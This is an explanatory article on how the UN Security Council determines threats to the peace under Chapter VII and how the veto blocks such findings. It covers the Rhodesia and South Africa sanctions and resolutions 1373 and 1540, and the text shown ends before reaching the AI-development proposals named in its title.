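# Security Council findings of a threat to the peace, the veto, and proposals to halt AI development

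## How the Security Council declares a threat to the peace, and how a veto stops it

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and, under the UN Charter of 1945, primary responsibility for maintaining international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have one vote each, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Assembly can only make recommendations on questions of war and peace, but the Council can make decisions that bind member states. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter (Articles 39 to 51), which lets it order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. International lawyers call that finding a determination, and any of the five permanent members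 can block it with a single negative vote, known as a veto.

A "threat to the peace" is the loosest of these grounds, and the Council has found one even when no army had crossed a border. *Petulant and Contrary* (Paige, 2017), a doctoral thesis on how the permanent members argue about the phrase, lists determinations that rested on apartheid in South Africa, refugee movements, terrorism, civil war and the defence of democracy.

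### From draft to binding order

One or more members, called "penholders", write a draft resolution and negotiate its wording with the others, mostly in private. The Council then votes in a public meeting. A typical Chapter VII resolution has the determination in its opening paragraphs, then the words "Acting under Chapter VII", then the measures in numbered paragraphs. The Council normally means to bind states when it "decides" that they shall do something, but not when it "urges" or "encourages" them to do it.

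Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, the Council determines that a threat exists and then either makes recommendations or decides on measures. Article 40 allows the Council to call on the parties to take provisional steps that keep the situation from getting worse, such as a ceasefire or a withdrawal of troops, without affecting anyone's legal claims. Article 41 covers measures that don't involve armed force. Its text mentions cutting off trade, transport, post and radio and breaking diplomatic relations, but the words "may include" leave the list open. *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, the UN's own guide to this part of the Charter, lists under Article 41 the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda and a fund to compensate for damage from an invasion, alongside the more familiar arms embargoes and travel bans.

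Article 42 allows the Council to use force when it considers that non-military measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", so it need not try sanctions first. The drafters expected states to make troops available to the Council through special agreements under Article 43, but no state ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises peacekeepers, multinational forces or regional organisations to use force, and no government has to send soldiers.

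Governments must apply the sanctions the Security Council decides on. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 48 the Council may address a decision to all of them or only to some. Under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting obligations under other international agreements. Once the Council has decided on an embargo, a government must therefore impose it even if one of its trade agreements forbids it.

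Chapter VII also removes a defence that governments otherwise have. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. A government can object that its treatment of its own population is its own affair. That objection has legal force against most UN bodies, but not against Chapter VII sanctions.

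### Why the drafters left the phrase undefined

Delegates settled the text at San Francisco in the spring of 1945, working from proposals that the great powers had drafted the year before at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington. The United Nations records of the conference show that Bolivia and the Philippines proposed tighter wording, with criteria for identifying an aggressor, but the committee on enforcement decided against defining aggression. A drafting subcommittee then tried to separate threats to the peace from breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. Under its proposal, the Council would take measures against a threat "if necessary" and could first call on the parties to comply with provisional steps, but it "should decide" on measures in response to a breach or an act of aggression.

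The full committee acknowledged that this distinction was clear but rejected it because delegates feared it would limit the Council's discretion. China proposed a text closer to the Dumbarton Oaks original, which the committee approved by a large majority and which became Articles 39 and 40 almost word for word. The Belgian delegate, Henri Rolin, withdrew the subcommittee's draft on condition that the committee's report record how delegates understood the new text. They understood the Council's freedom to hold back, or to begin with provisional measures, to apply above all to a presumed threat of war. If flagrant aggression endangered a member state's existence, they unanimously expected enforcement without delay.

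New Zealand wanted enforcement decisions to require the General Assembly's agreement. Most of the powers that spoke replied that enforcement had to be quick to be effective, and that letting a second body ratify or revise the Council's measures would slow it down. The committee voted the idea down several times.

Because the Council has so much discretion, nobody can tell from the Charter what it will treat as a threat. Legal scholars have called its findings "fluid and arbitrary". Paige tested that view by examining the permanent members' speeches in twenty-two case studies, from Spain in 1946 to chemical weapons in 2013. She found no working definition for the Council as a whole, but she did find that each permanent member reasoned consistently. If she is right, studying those five governments is a better way to predict a determination than studying the Charter's wording. However, the speeches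 are justifications, and a government's motives for a vote may differ from the reasons it gives.

### Weaker findings, and measures without a finding

Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, has a lower threshold. Under Article 34, the Council may investigate a dispute or situation to determine whether its continuance is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". If it is, Chapter VI allows the Council only to recommend steps such as negotiation, mediation or going to court. In 1946, for example, a subcommittee of the Council concluded that Franco's government in Spain was likely to endanger peace but was not yet a threat to it within the meaning of Article 39. On that reading, the Council could not impose sanctions.

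According to the UN's guide, the Council must make a determination before it takes enforcement measures, but in practice it has not always done so expressly. In March 1998 it acted under Chapter VII to impose an arms embargo on Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo (resolution 1160), but the text does not expressly determine that there was a threat. In July 2002 it asked the International Criminal Court to delay for a year any cases against peacekeepers from states that had not joined the Court (resolution 1422). Canada and others objected that there was no threat to the peace to justify using Chapter VII. Governments have generally treated the words "Acting under Chapter VII" as implying the finding, though its absence can also be seen as a legal defect.

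Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council's work, explains in *Living with the Veto* (2026) that Council members sometimes leave the relevant Charter chapter unnamed because this "constructive ambiguity" helps them to agree. Whether such a text is binding then depends on how it is interpreted. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, addressed this question in 1971, after the Council had asked for its opinion on South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. The judges advised that Article 25 is not confined to Chapter VII decisions, and that interpreting a resolution requires considering its wording, the debates before it and the Charter provisions that the Council invoked.

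### Counting the votes

Under Article 27, procedural decisions need any nine of the fifteen votes, and all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five permanent members to vote yes. But since its early years the Council has allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court accepted this practice in the same 1971 opinion.

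Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members to adopt a resolution. The ten elected members could adopt one on their own if all five permanent members abstained. Seven elected members can block any draft without a veto by withholding their votes, since that leaves at most eight of the nine votes needed.

Votes from 2025 and 2026 show most of the combinations. The 2026 figures come from the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Israel & the Middle East 2000-Present*.

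| Draft | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire in Gaza, 18 September 2025 | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Defeated by veto |
| Shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, 7 April 2026 | 11 | 2 (China, Russia) | 2 | Defeated by veto |
| Condemning Iranian attacks on Gulf states, 11 March 2026 | 13 | 0 | 2 (China, Russia) | Adopted |
| Halt to hostilities in the Middle East, 11 March 2026 | 4 | 2 (one of them the United States) | 9 | Defeated, short of nine votes |
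| Invented example: the only "no" comes from an elected member | 14 | 1 | 0 | Adopted |

By the usual convention, the 4 to 2 vote was not a US veto, although the Jewish Virtual Library labels it one. A permanent member's negative vote does not count as a veto when the draft lacks the required number of positive votes (UK government, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council*, 2015).

The veto covers recommendations on substance as well as orders, as the Hormuz vote illustrates. The draft sought only to "strongly encourage" states with an interest in the strait's shipping routes, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador still objected to it as "political and legal cover" for further attacks on his country, UN News reported. His objection helps explain why governments fight over texts that would not compel anyone.

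The great powers made the veto a condition of founding the UN. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any Council member could block action, and the UN's sponsors presented a veto limited to five members as an improvement. They argued jointly at San Francisco that permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they disagreed with. When smaller states resisted, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped his own copy in two. Abolishing the veto now would require a Charter amendment under Article 108, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

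### When a member must abstain, and who decides what is procedural

Article 27(3) requires a Council member that is party to a dispute, whether permanent or elected, to abstain from votes on it under Chapter VI, on the principle that nobody should judge their own case. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, which lets the Council order embargoes or send armies, because the founding powers would not accept enforcement against themselves, or with their own forces, over their objection. A permanent member can therefore lawfully veto a finding that it has threatened the peace.

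Even under Chapter VI, Council members have largely stopped following the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and a scholar's count of sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In 1960 Argentina, then an elected member, cited the rule when it did not take part in a vote on its own complaint that the transfer of Adolf Eichmann to Israel had violated its sovereignty. After Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway's delegate said that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained. Questions that Council members have never resolved complicate this objection: what separates a "dispute" from a "situation", who counts as a party, and whether a draft that names no chapter falls under Chapter VI.

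In 1945 the sponsoring governments declared that, if members disagreed over whether a matter was procedural, the Council should settle the question by a vote subject to the veto. This allowed a "double veto", in which a permanent member votes against treating a matter as procedural, which makes it substantive, and then votes against the proposal itself. The Soviet Union did this in May 1948 to stop a subcommittee from hearing evidence on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

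Presidents of the Council, an office that rotates monthly among the members, have got round the veto by ruling that a matter is procedural. Such a ruling stands unless enough members vote to overturn it. In September 1950, one stopped the Nationalist Chinese delegate from keeping out a representative of the government in Beijing. Members now accept that the veto does not apply to the Council's agenda, its invitations to speak, or its decisions to send a blocked crisis to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. But they argue about such matters more often than they used to. The United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2024* counts a record eight procedural votes that year, up from three in 2023.

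### Are there legal limits?

Article 24 obliges the Council to act in accordance with the Purposes and Principles of the UN. It is less clear whether anyone can enforce that obligation, and two legal episodes of the 1990s suggest somewhat different answers.

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes in detention camps in 1992, argued that the Council had no power to create the Yugoslavia tribunal that was trying him. In October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber held that it could examine this question to establish its own jurisdiction. In a passage that Paige quotes, the judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression, but added that determining one "is not a totally unfettered discretion" and must at least stay within the Charter's Purposes and Principles. They ruled for the Council, finding that an internal armed conflict could amount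 to a threat and that Article 41 was broad enough to let the Council create a court. The principle is clear, but the judges who stated it owed their posts to the resolution under challenge, and their ruling binds no other court.

In the Lockerbie case, three years earlier, Britain and the United States wanted Libya to surrender two men they accused of blowing up Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988. Libya answered that the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft, allowed it to try the men itself, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court for interim protection against coercion. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council determined that Libya's conduct was a threat to the peace and imposed sanctions (resolution 748). On 14 April the Court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. The judges reasoned that Article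 25 required all parties to carry out the Council's decisions, that this duty appeared on its face to cover resolution 748, and that under Article 103 that duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention.

These were interim orders, and the judges said they were not ruling definitively on the resolution's legal effect. The parties dropped the case in 2003 before a final judgment. In practice, the Council's resolution had still displaced the treaty right on which a pending lawsuit depended. Paige reads the Lockerbie case as leaving the Council's authority unquestioned, and notes that judges at the Rwanda tribunal took up the suggestion that no court can review a determination. The Tadić judges described a limit, but no court has annulled a determination for crossing it.

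In a newer argument, the law professor Jennifer Trahan contends that a permanent member breaks international law when it vetoes action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. She bases this on the Purposes and Principles of the Charter, the Genocide and Geneva Conventions, and *jus cogens*, the small set of norms from which no state may depart. Sceptics reply that the Council has no legal duty to stop atrocities, so a veto cannot violate one. According to Security Council Report, one sceptic points to the 2005 World Summit declaration on the "responsibility to protect" populations, which governments worded carefully to avoid creating such a duty. Trahan has suggested that the General Assembly ask the International Court for an advisory opinion, and Slovenia's president urged the Assembly to do so in September 2025.

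The main question is whether a state's own obligations, such as its duty to prevent genocide, also govern how it votes in the Council. Trahan's case is more plausible as a claim about states' votes than as one about what the Council as a body must do. But even a favourable opinion would leave open who could disregard an unlawful veto, since Article 27 contains no exception for one. Most governments have settled for requesting voluntary restraint. A French and Mexican declaration on withholding the veto in cases of mass atrocity has 107 supporters, and a broader code of conduct has 130. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

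### The record in numbers

By the end of 2025, permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to a table that Loraine Sievers and Sam Daws maintain for their handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. The totals by country exclude two of the 320, which were cast in private votes on appointing a Secretary-General. The raw totals also overstate how much the Soviet Union obstructed action on war and peace, because it used 51 of its vetoes to keep applicants out of the UN. The right-hand column below excludes these membership votes, following Sievers and Daws's *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*.

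| Permanent member | Vetoes to end of 2025 | Without votes on UN membership |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | 104 |
| United States | 94 | 87 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 318 | 258 |

Russia and China each cast another veto in April 2026, against the Hormuz draft. Britain and France have not cast one since December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking condemnation of the US invasion of Panama. The United States first used its veto in 1970 and has since used it more than any other member, most often to shield Israel. China's use of the veto has also changed. It has cast 15 of its vetoes since the start of 2007, all alongside Russia.

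The permanent members have used the veto more often since 2015. They cast 36 vetoes from 1990 to 2014, fewer than one and a half a year, and 47 from 2015 to 2024, nearly five a year. The seven drafts they defeated in 2024 were the most since 1986. In 2025 they cast four vetoes, two by Russia on amendments to a text about Ukraine and two by the United States on Gaza.

The votes on the war in Gaza show that one permanent member can block a draft that every other Council member supports. When the United States vetoed a ceasefire draft on 18 September 2025, it had already vetoed four others, by the count in Global Issues' *Security Council* (2025). Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) points out that all ten elected members jointly wrote both of the drafts the United States blocked that year. The other four permanent members also voted in favour, so each draft failed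 with fourteen of the fifteen members supporting it.

Chapter VII resolutions are harder to count than vetoes, partly because the Council sometimes doesn't name the chapter, but it has clearly used Chapter VII more often since the Cold War. In more than four decades of Cold War, it imposed only two sets of mandatory sanctions, on Southern Rhodesia and on South Africa. In 1996 alone, it adopted nine resolutions under Chapter VII. According to the United Nations, the Council adopted 44 resolutions of all kinds in 2025, so even in a divided period, vetoes are the exception among drafts that reach a vote.

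Veto counts miss much of the opposition from permanent members, because penholders seldom table a text that they expect to lose. If a permanent member makes clear that it will vote no, they usually drop the draft or weaken it until the objection goes away, and neither outcome is counted as a veto. Diplomats call this the hidden or "pocket" veto. Security Council Report links such threats to the Council's failures over Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan, but concedes that they are very hard to document, because a written record exists only if someone circulates the draft as an official document, and a threat may be no more than a known position. A permanent member can also vote no without adding to its veto total if it persuades enough other members to abstain that the draft falls short of the nine votes it needs. During 2025 several members pressed for months for a resolution or a formal statement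 on the civil war in Myanmar, mainly against Chinese and Russian resistance. The Council produced one press statement, and the table of vetoes for that year has no entry for Myanmar.

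## Southern Rhodesia and South Africa: the first binding sanctions

Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, the two targets of mandatory sanctions during the Cold War, both had white minority governments. Critics of sanctions disputed that either government threatened anyone outside its borders. Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony where about 220,000 white people ruled some four million Africans. Settlers had run most of its internal affairs since 1923, but Britain kept supervisory powers and refused to grant independence unless Africans gained a larger share of the legislature. On 11 November 1965 the colony's prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence without British consent.

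### The resolutions on Rhodesia

On 12 November the Security Council called on states not to recognise Smith's government. Eight days later, in resolution 217 (1965), it described the situation as "extremely grave" and determined that "its continuance in time constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Governments could read those words as a finding under Article 39 or as a warning that one would follow. The Council asked states to do their utmost to break off economic relations, but did not order them to.

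In April 1966 an oil tanker, the *Joanna V*, reached Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique with a pipeline to Rhodesia, and a second tanker was approaching. Britain had warships in the area but no general right in peacetime to stop foreign merchant ships on the high seas, so it asked the Council for authority. In resolution 221 the Council found that "the resulting situation" was a threat to the peace. The immediate danger was that oil would help the rebels hold out. The Council called on Britain to keep tankers carrying oil for Rhodesia out of Beira, "by the use of force if necessary". It gave this authority to Britain alone, and only for Beira.

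Smith then rejected a settlement that he had discussed with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and Britain returned to the Council. On 16 December 1966, the Council adopted resolution 232 by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions. Citing Articles 39 and 41, the Council determined that "the present situation in Southern Rhodesia" constituted a threat to international peace and security. It ordered member states to stop importing chrome, asbestos, iron ore, tobacco, sugar, copper and some other goods from Rhodesia, and to stop supplying it with arms and oil. These were the first mandatory sanctions in the UN's history.

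France and the Soviet Union were among those abstaining, and South Africa and Portugal argued that the resolution was therefore invalid. In *Rhodesia and the United Nations*, the Yale lawyers Myres McDougal and Reisman (1968) answered by citing the British lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, who had counted some 107 occasions on which the Council treated an abstention as concurrence. In May 1968 the Council unanimously extended the ban to almost all trade (resolution 253). It reaffirmed that the situation in Southern Rhodesia was a threat to the peace, allowed exceptions such as medical supplies, and set up a committee to monitor compliance.

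Britain wanted the finding because it had decided not to use its army against the rebels and could not make an embargo work alone. It could legally cut off trade with its own colony, but Rhodesia was landlocked and traded through its neighbours, and only a Council decision could oblige other governments to join in. Fenwick (1967) explained in *When Is There a Threat to the Peace?* that Britain went to the UN hoping collective action would succeed where its own measures had not. Britain's request also weakened the objection from Article 2(7), which protects a state's domestic affairs, because the state legally responsible for Rhodesia had itself brought the matter to the Council.

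### The objection that Rhodesia threatened nobody

Dean Acheson, who had been US secretary of state under President Truman, attacked the policy in a letter to the *Washington Post* a few days before the vote on resolution 232. The newspaper had written of the white minority's "transgressions", and Acheson asked, "Transgressions against what? What international obligations have they violated?" He argued that whatever the Rhodesians had done, they had done within their own country. In a speech to American lawyers, he accused the United States and Britain of conspiring to overthrow the Rhodesian government, according to a press caption held by Digital Commonwealth, *An accusation*. Members of Congress made similar arguments. Representative Gurney of Florida asked whose peace Rhodesia was breaching "besides Harold Wilson's".

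McDougal and Reisman replied that the Council does not need to find anyone guilty of a violation, because its main concern under Chapter VII is to keep the peace, and deciding who caused a crisis is secondary. They also pointed out that Article 39 provides for measures to "maintain or restore" peace, so the Council can act while a danger is still developing as well as after a breach.

McDougal and Reisman rejected the domestic jurisdiction objection, arguing that a matter stops being purely domestic once it endangers other states. They added that UN members had accepted human rights obligations in the Charter, and that Article 55 links respect for those rights to peaceful relations between nations. Some critics called it hypocritical to punish Rhodesia while ignoring abuses elsewhere. McDougal and Reisman conceded that equal treatment was the ideal, but argued that in a world without central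 authority, enforcement depends on where there is an opportunity to act.

McDougal and Reisman had the stronger legal argument. Article 39 requires a threat to the peace, not an offence, so Acheson's question about violated obligations does not defeat the finding. In using the phrase "their own country", he also assumed a status that no government had recognised. But McDougal and Reisman argued more persuasively that the Council was entitled to make the finding than that the danger was real.

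Fenwick concentrated on that weakness. He thought that any threat in 1966 came from African states prepared to intervene against Smith. The Organization of African Unity had called on its members to impose sanctions and help the Zimbabwean people. Fenwick asked whether the Council should have restrained those states instead, and suggested that the UN's repeated declarations of a threat had helped create one. He also warned that the same reasoning might justify intervention over discrimination in a dozen other countries.

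Later events weakened part of his argument. In the 1970s guerrillas fought Smith's government from bases in Zambia and Mozambique, and Rhodesian forces raided both countries, so it had been reasonable in 1966 to expect the conflict to spread. But his worry about the precedent is still a serious one. If the Council may treat the likely reactions of a state's neighbours as a threat posed by the state itself, it could bring almost any kind of severe repression under Chapter VII.

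### Chrome, oil and the Byrd Amendment

South Africa and the Portuguese authorities in Mozambique kept trading with Rhodesia. The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira until 1975, but oil reached Rhodesia through South Africa and another Mozambican port, Lourenço Marques. Cervenka (1971) observed that Rhodesia had survived for more than five years although no government had recognised it.

Evasion was widespread but hard to measure. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined American compliance in 1977 but could not judge how far US companies were obeying the sanctions. It noted that the Council's records contained many alleged violations by companies and individuals in many member states. Some of the trade was open. The Security Council's sanctions committee, in annexes to a report with trade data for 1974, had separate categories for American imports of chrome and nickel and for transactions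 that governments had knowingly allowed.

The American imports were legal under US law. Rhodesia was a major source of chrome, which goes into stainless steel, and after the sanctions the United States relied more on Soviet supplies. In 1971 Congress added a clause to a military procurement bill that stopped the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States was importing the same material from a communist one. The clause became known as the Byrd Amendment after its sponsor, Senator Harry F. Byrd Jr. President Nixon signed the bill on 17 November, and the amendment took effect at the start of 1972. According to WordDisk's *Byrd Amendment (1971)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the United States imported $13.3 million worth of Rhodesian chrome, nickel and asbestos that year.

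The United States had voted for the sanctions and was now openly breaking them. *The U.S. Congress and the Rhodesian Chrome Issue*, an article from the period, quotes a commentator who called the law a "chrome-plated treaty violation". In resolution 314 of February 1972, the Council declared, without naming the United States, that any legislation permitting such imports was contrary to states' obligations. The Council could go no further without American consent, since the United States could veto any penalty against itself.

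Members of the Congressional Black Caucus, Zimbabwean exiles and others sued to stop the imports. Their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights acknowledge in *Diggs v. Schultz* that the case failed to overturn the amendment, although it made it easier for later plaintiffs to get into court. In American law a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty, so a US court could regard the imports as a breach of international law but have no power to stop them. The GAO described American importers as "legally not complying" with the sanctions.

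Congress ended the breach with *An Act To amend the United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1977), signed on 18 March 1977, which allowed the president to enforce the Rhodesian sanctions "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". The Council lifted the sanctions in December 1979, after the parties had agreed on a transition to majority rule. A binding resolution had not secured compliance even from a permanent member that supported it, because that member's legislature could still pass a conflicting law.

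### South Africa and the Western vetoes

South Africa was an independent UN member, so the Council could not rely on the consent of a colonial power. *The Apartheid Issue at the Security Council* (Stultz, 1989) dates the Council's first debate on apartheid to 1960, after police shot protesters at Sharpeville. In August 1963 African states proposed a resolution describing the situation as "seriously endangering" international peace, then agreed to replace "endangering" with "disturbing". The American delegate, Charles Yost, explained that even a serious disturbance did not come under Chapter VII, so the resolution's arms embargo was voluntary. For the next fourteen years, diplomats used "seriously disturbing" as a code phrase for voluntary measures.

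Supporters of sanctions also tried to settle whether sanctions would work. A committee of Council members, in which France refused to take part, met 38 times in 1964 and 1965 to study the question. All the members agreed that South Africa's economy was vulnerable in some important areas, but the majority thought that it "would not be readily susceptible to economic measures" and that nobody could predict how long sanctions would take to have an effect.

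Stultz counts 39 Council votes on apartheid between 1960 and April 1988, excluding votes on Namibia, which South Africa occupied. France, Britain and the United States vetoed eight of the proposals, all in 1974 or later. In October 1974 all three vetoed a recommendation to expel South Africa from the UN. In 1975 and 1976 they vetoed proposals for mandatory arms embargoes over Namibia.

The three governments vetoed again on 31 October 1977, after Benin, Libya and Mauritius, acting for the African states, asked the Council to vote on four drafts. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2045th Meeting* (1977), members unanimously adopted the first, which condemned South African repression. The other three each received ten votes in favour and five against, with Canada and West Germany joining the three vetoing powers. One would have declared South Africa's policies and actions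 a grave threat to international peace, and another would have imposed a mandatory arms embargo.

The Western members had already said they would support an arms embargo, but not on the African states' terms. The American ambassador, Andrew Young, argued that Western governments had to act together, because otherwise an American-owned subsidiary abroad could do what US law forbade at home. Canada's ambassador said such measures would work only if the Council adopted them unanimously. The African delegates replied that they were bound by decisions of the Organization of African Unity and followed the lead of the South African liberation movements.

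### A threat defined by acquiring arms

Four days later all fifteen members of the Security Council adopted resolution 418 (1977), a compromise based on an Indian draft. In place of the declaration that the Western powers had vetoed, the Council cited the South African government's conduct and determined that the country's acquisition of "arms and related material" was a threat to international peace and security.

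The Council thus identified the threat to the peace as South Africa's acquisition of a military capability. It did not have to say that South Africa was about to attack anyone, or that apartheid was itself a threat to the peace. The finding applied to weapons in the hands of this government, whose violence at home and attacks on neighbouring states were described in the preamble, and not to arms purchases in general.

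The wording also narrowed the remedy, because a finding about arms supported an arms embargo, while a total trade embargo would have been a natural response if apartheid had been the threat. The Council ordered states to stop supplying weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, paramilitary police equipment and spare parts, and to grant no more licences for making them. It only "called upon" them to review existing contracts and licences. It also noted with concern that South Africa was close to producing nuclear weapons, and prohibited any cooperation with it in developing them.

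Delegates immediately disagreed about the meaning of the finding in the debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *2046th Meeting* (1977). Britain pointed to the key paragraph for its view of the threat, and said it did not read "acts of aggression" in the preamble in the technical sense of Article 39. Mauritius insisted on reading the preamble and the finding together, and said it could hardly have accepted the finding otherwise. Pakistan welcomed what it took to be a recognition that South Africa's policies and acts threatened peace. Britain's reading is closer to the words of the finding, and the Security Council repeated the wording about South Africa's acquisition of arms in resolution 421 that December.

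### Why the Western votes changed

In September 1977 the activist Steve Biko died in police custody, and on 19 October the South African government banned eighteen anti-apartheid organisations. Young told the Council that these measures were a major change, because the government had chosen to silence all its opponents, black and white. He also acknowledged that voluntary embargoes had not stopped the flow of arms, and expressed alarm that South Africa might explode a nuclear device. The US House of Representatives condemned the crackdown by 347 votes to 54.

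African pressure mattered too. *In Transition*, Zavelo's thesis on American policy in these years, recounts that President Carter ordered vetoes of sanctions on trade, investment and nuclear cooperation, and supported the arms embargo a few days later as that pressure grew. The meeting records suggest a less abrupt change, since Britain had promised on 28 October to support an arms embargo, and Young announced Carter's support before the 31 October vetoes. By supporting the narrower measure, the Western powers could respond to the crackdown without giving up their trade.

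The mandatory embargo also added little, because the United States and West Germany had observed voluntary ones since 1963. Benin's delegate complained that the Council had waited until South Africa was militarily self-sufficient, and Pakistan's delegate expected the effect to be largely symbolic. Time's *But the short-term effect may be to rally whites behind Vorster* also described the country as virtually self-sufficient in arms production. Stultz concludes that the embargo then encouraged South Africa to expand its arms industry, and by 1989 he ranked it among the world's most important exporters of military hardware. The Council had found that any acquisition of arms by South Africa threatened the peace, but it ordered other states only to stop supplying weapons, equipment and manufacturing licences, so South Africa could still make its own arms.

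India's delegate thought that resolution 418 implicitly promised further sanctions, but Western governments did not. When officials from the United States, Canada, France, West Germany and Britain met in March 1978, none was considering a complete economic embargo, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts*. Western members vetoed four more proposals on apartheid between 1981 and 1988. By 1985, however, Britain and the United States no longer disputed that South Africa was a threat to the peace, and opposed mandatory economic sanctions by arguing mainly that they would not work.

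## Terrorism and weapons proliferation: orders addressed to every state

The sanctions on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa bound every UN member, but each set dealt with one government, and the Council could lift them when that government gave way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council declared a whole kind of danger to be a threat to the peace, without reference to one country or crisis, and ordered all states to change their own laws in response. International lawyers call this kind of danger a generic threat. The two main examples are resolution 1373 on terrorism (2001) and resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (2004).

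### Resolution 1373 and "any act" of terrorism

On 28 September 2001, in a meeting that lasted three minutes, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The resolution reaffirmed that the attacks on New York, Washington and Pennsylvania, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security. The Council's 1992 finding against Libya over the Lockerbie bombing had concerned Libya's own conduct. After 2001 the Council no longer needed to show that a particular state or group was dangerous, because its finding covered all international terrorism, including future acts.

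Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to make it a crime to fund terrorist acts, to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt them, to deny those people safe haven and to bring them to justice. States also had to tighten border controls and checks on identity papers. The Council did not define terrorism, so governments could use their own definitions, and it set no end date for these duties. It created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, and asked every government to report to the committee within 90 days.

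Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the Council drew on the text of a then-recent convention against the financing of terrorism when it wrote Resolution 1373. The Council only "called upon" states to join that convention, so a government could decline to join and still be bound by similar rules on terrorist funds.

### The 1992 summit statement

The Council treated weapons proliferation as a general danger long before it took general measures to stop it. On 31 January 1992, the heads of state and government of its members met in New York and declared, in a statement issued through the Council's president, that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace and security. The London research institute Chatham House regards that declaration as the precedent for the finding in resolution 1540.

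But the 1992 text was a statement, not a resolution under Chapter VII, and gave governments no new legal duties. In September 2003 the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained to the General Assembly that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years.

### The three duties in resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1540. In the preamble, the Council affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery is a threat to international peace and security. The binding duties are in the first three numbered paragraphs, where the Council "decides" what all states "shall" do.

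Paragraph 1 concerns a government's own conduct. No state may give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or the missiles and other unmanned systems that deliver them. A footnote defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Datan doubts whether this definition would have covered the nuclear smuggling ring that came to light shortly before the vote, run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the father of Pakistan's bomb programme. The ring was closely tied to the Pakistani state, and its lines of authority had been deliberately blurred so that officials could deny involvement.

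Under paragraph 2, states must pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from doing any of these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financiers. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" emphasizes terrorism, but the laws must also cover people with other motives, such as a smuggler who acts only for money. Arms Control Today's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD* notes that the Council left each state to decide what counts as "appropriate" and "effective".

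Paragraph 3 asks the most of ordinary industry. States must:

- keep account of sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports and goods in transit, including the financing and shipping of such trade, and punish violations.

The duty also covers "related materials", meaning items that could be used to make the weapons and are already covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists. The Council did not draw up its own list. South Africa's delegate warned before the vote that this could lead to conflicting interpretations, and that controls on materials with both civilian and military uses could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

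Governments promoted resolution 1540 as a measure against non-state actors, but paragraph 3 requires controls "to prevent the proliferation" of the weapons, whoever the buyer is. A state must therefore also control what its companies sell to foreign governments. Spain, a sponsor, defended the broad term, arguing that states can spread these weapons too.

### How the text was negotiated

President George W. Bush asked the Council for such a resolution in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. Britain had suggested a "Counter-Proliferation Committee" to its European Union partners earlier that year. The United States and Britain led the drafting, and Russia described itself as one of the initiators. Until March 2004 the five permanent members formally negotiated only among themselves, but Datan writes that they intentionally let other governments, the press and campaign groups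 follow the talks and comment because the subject was politically sensitive. According to Arms Control Today, the United States took nearly three months to write its proposal, three more to persuade the other four permanent members, and a final month to win over the elected members. But Datan writes that a first draft was circulating among the five as early as October.

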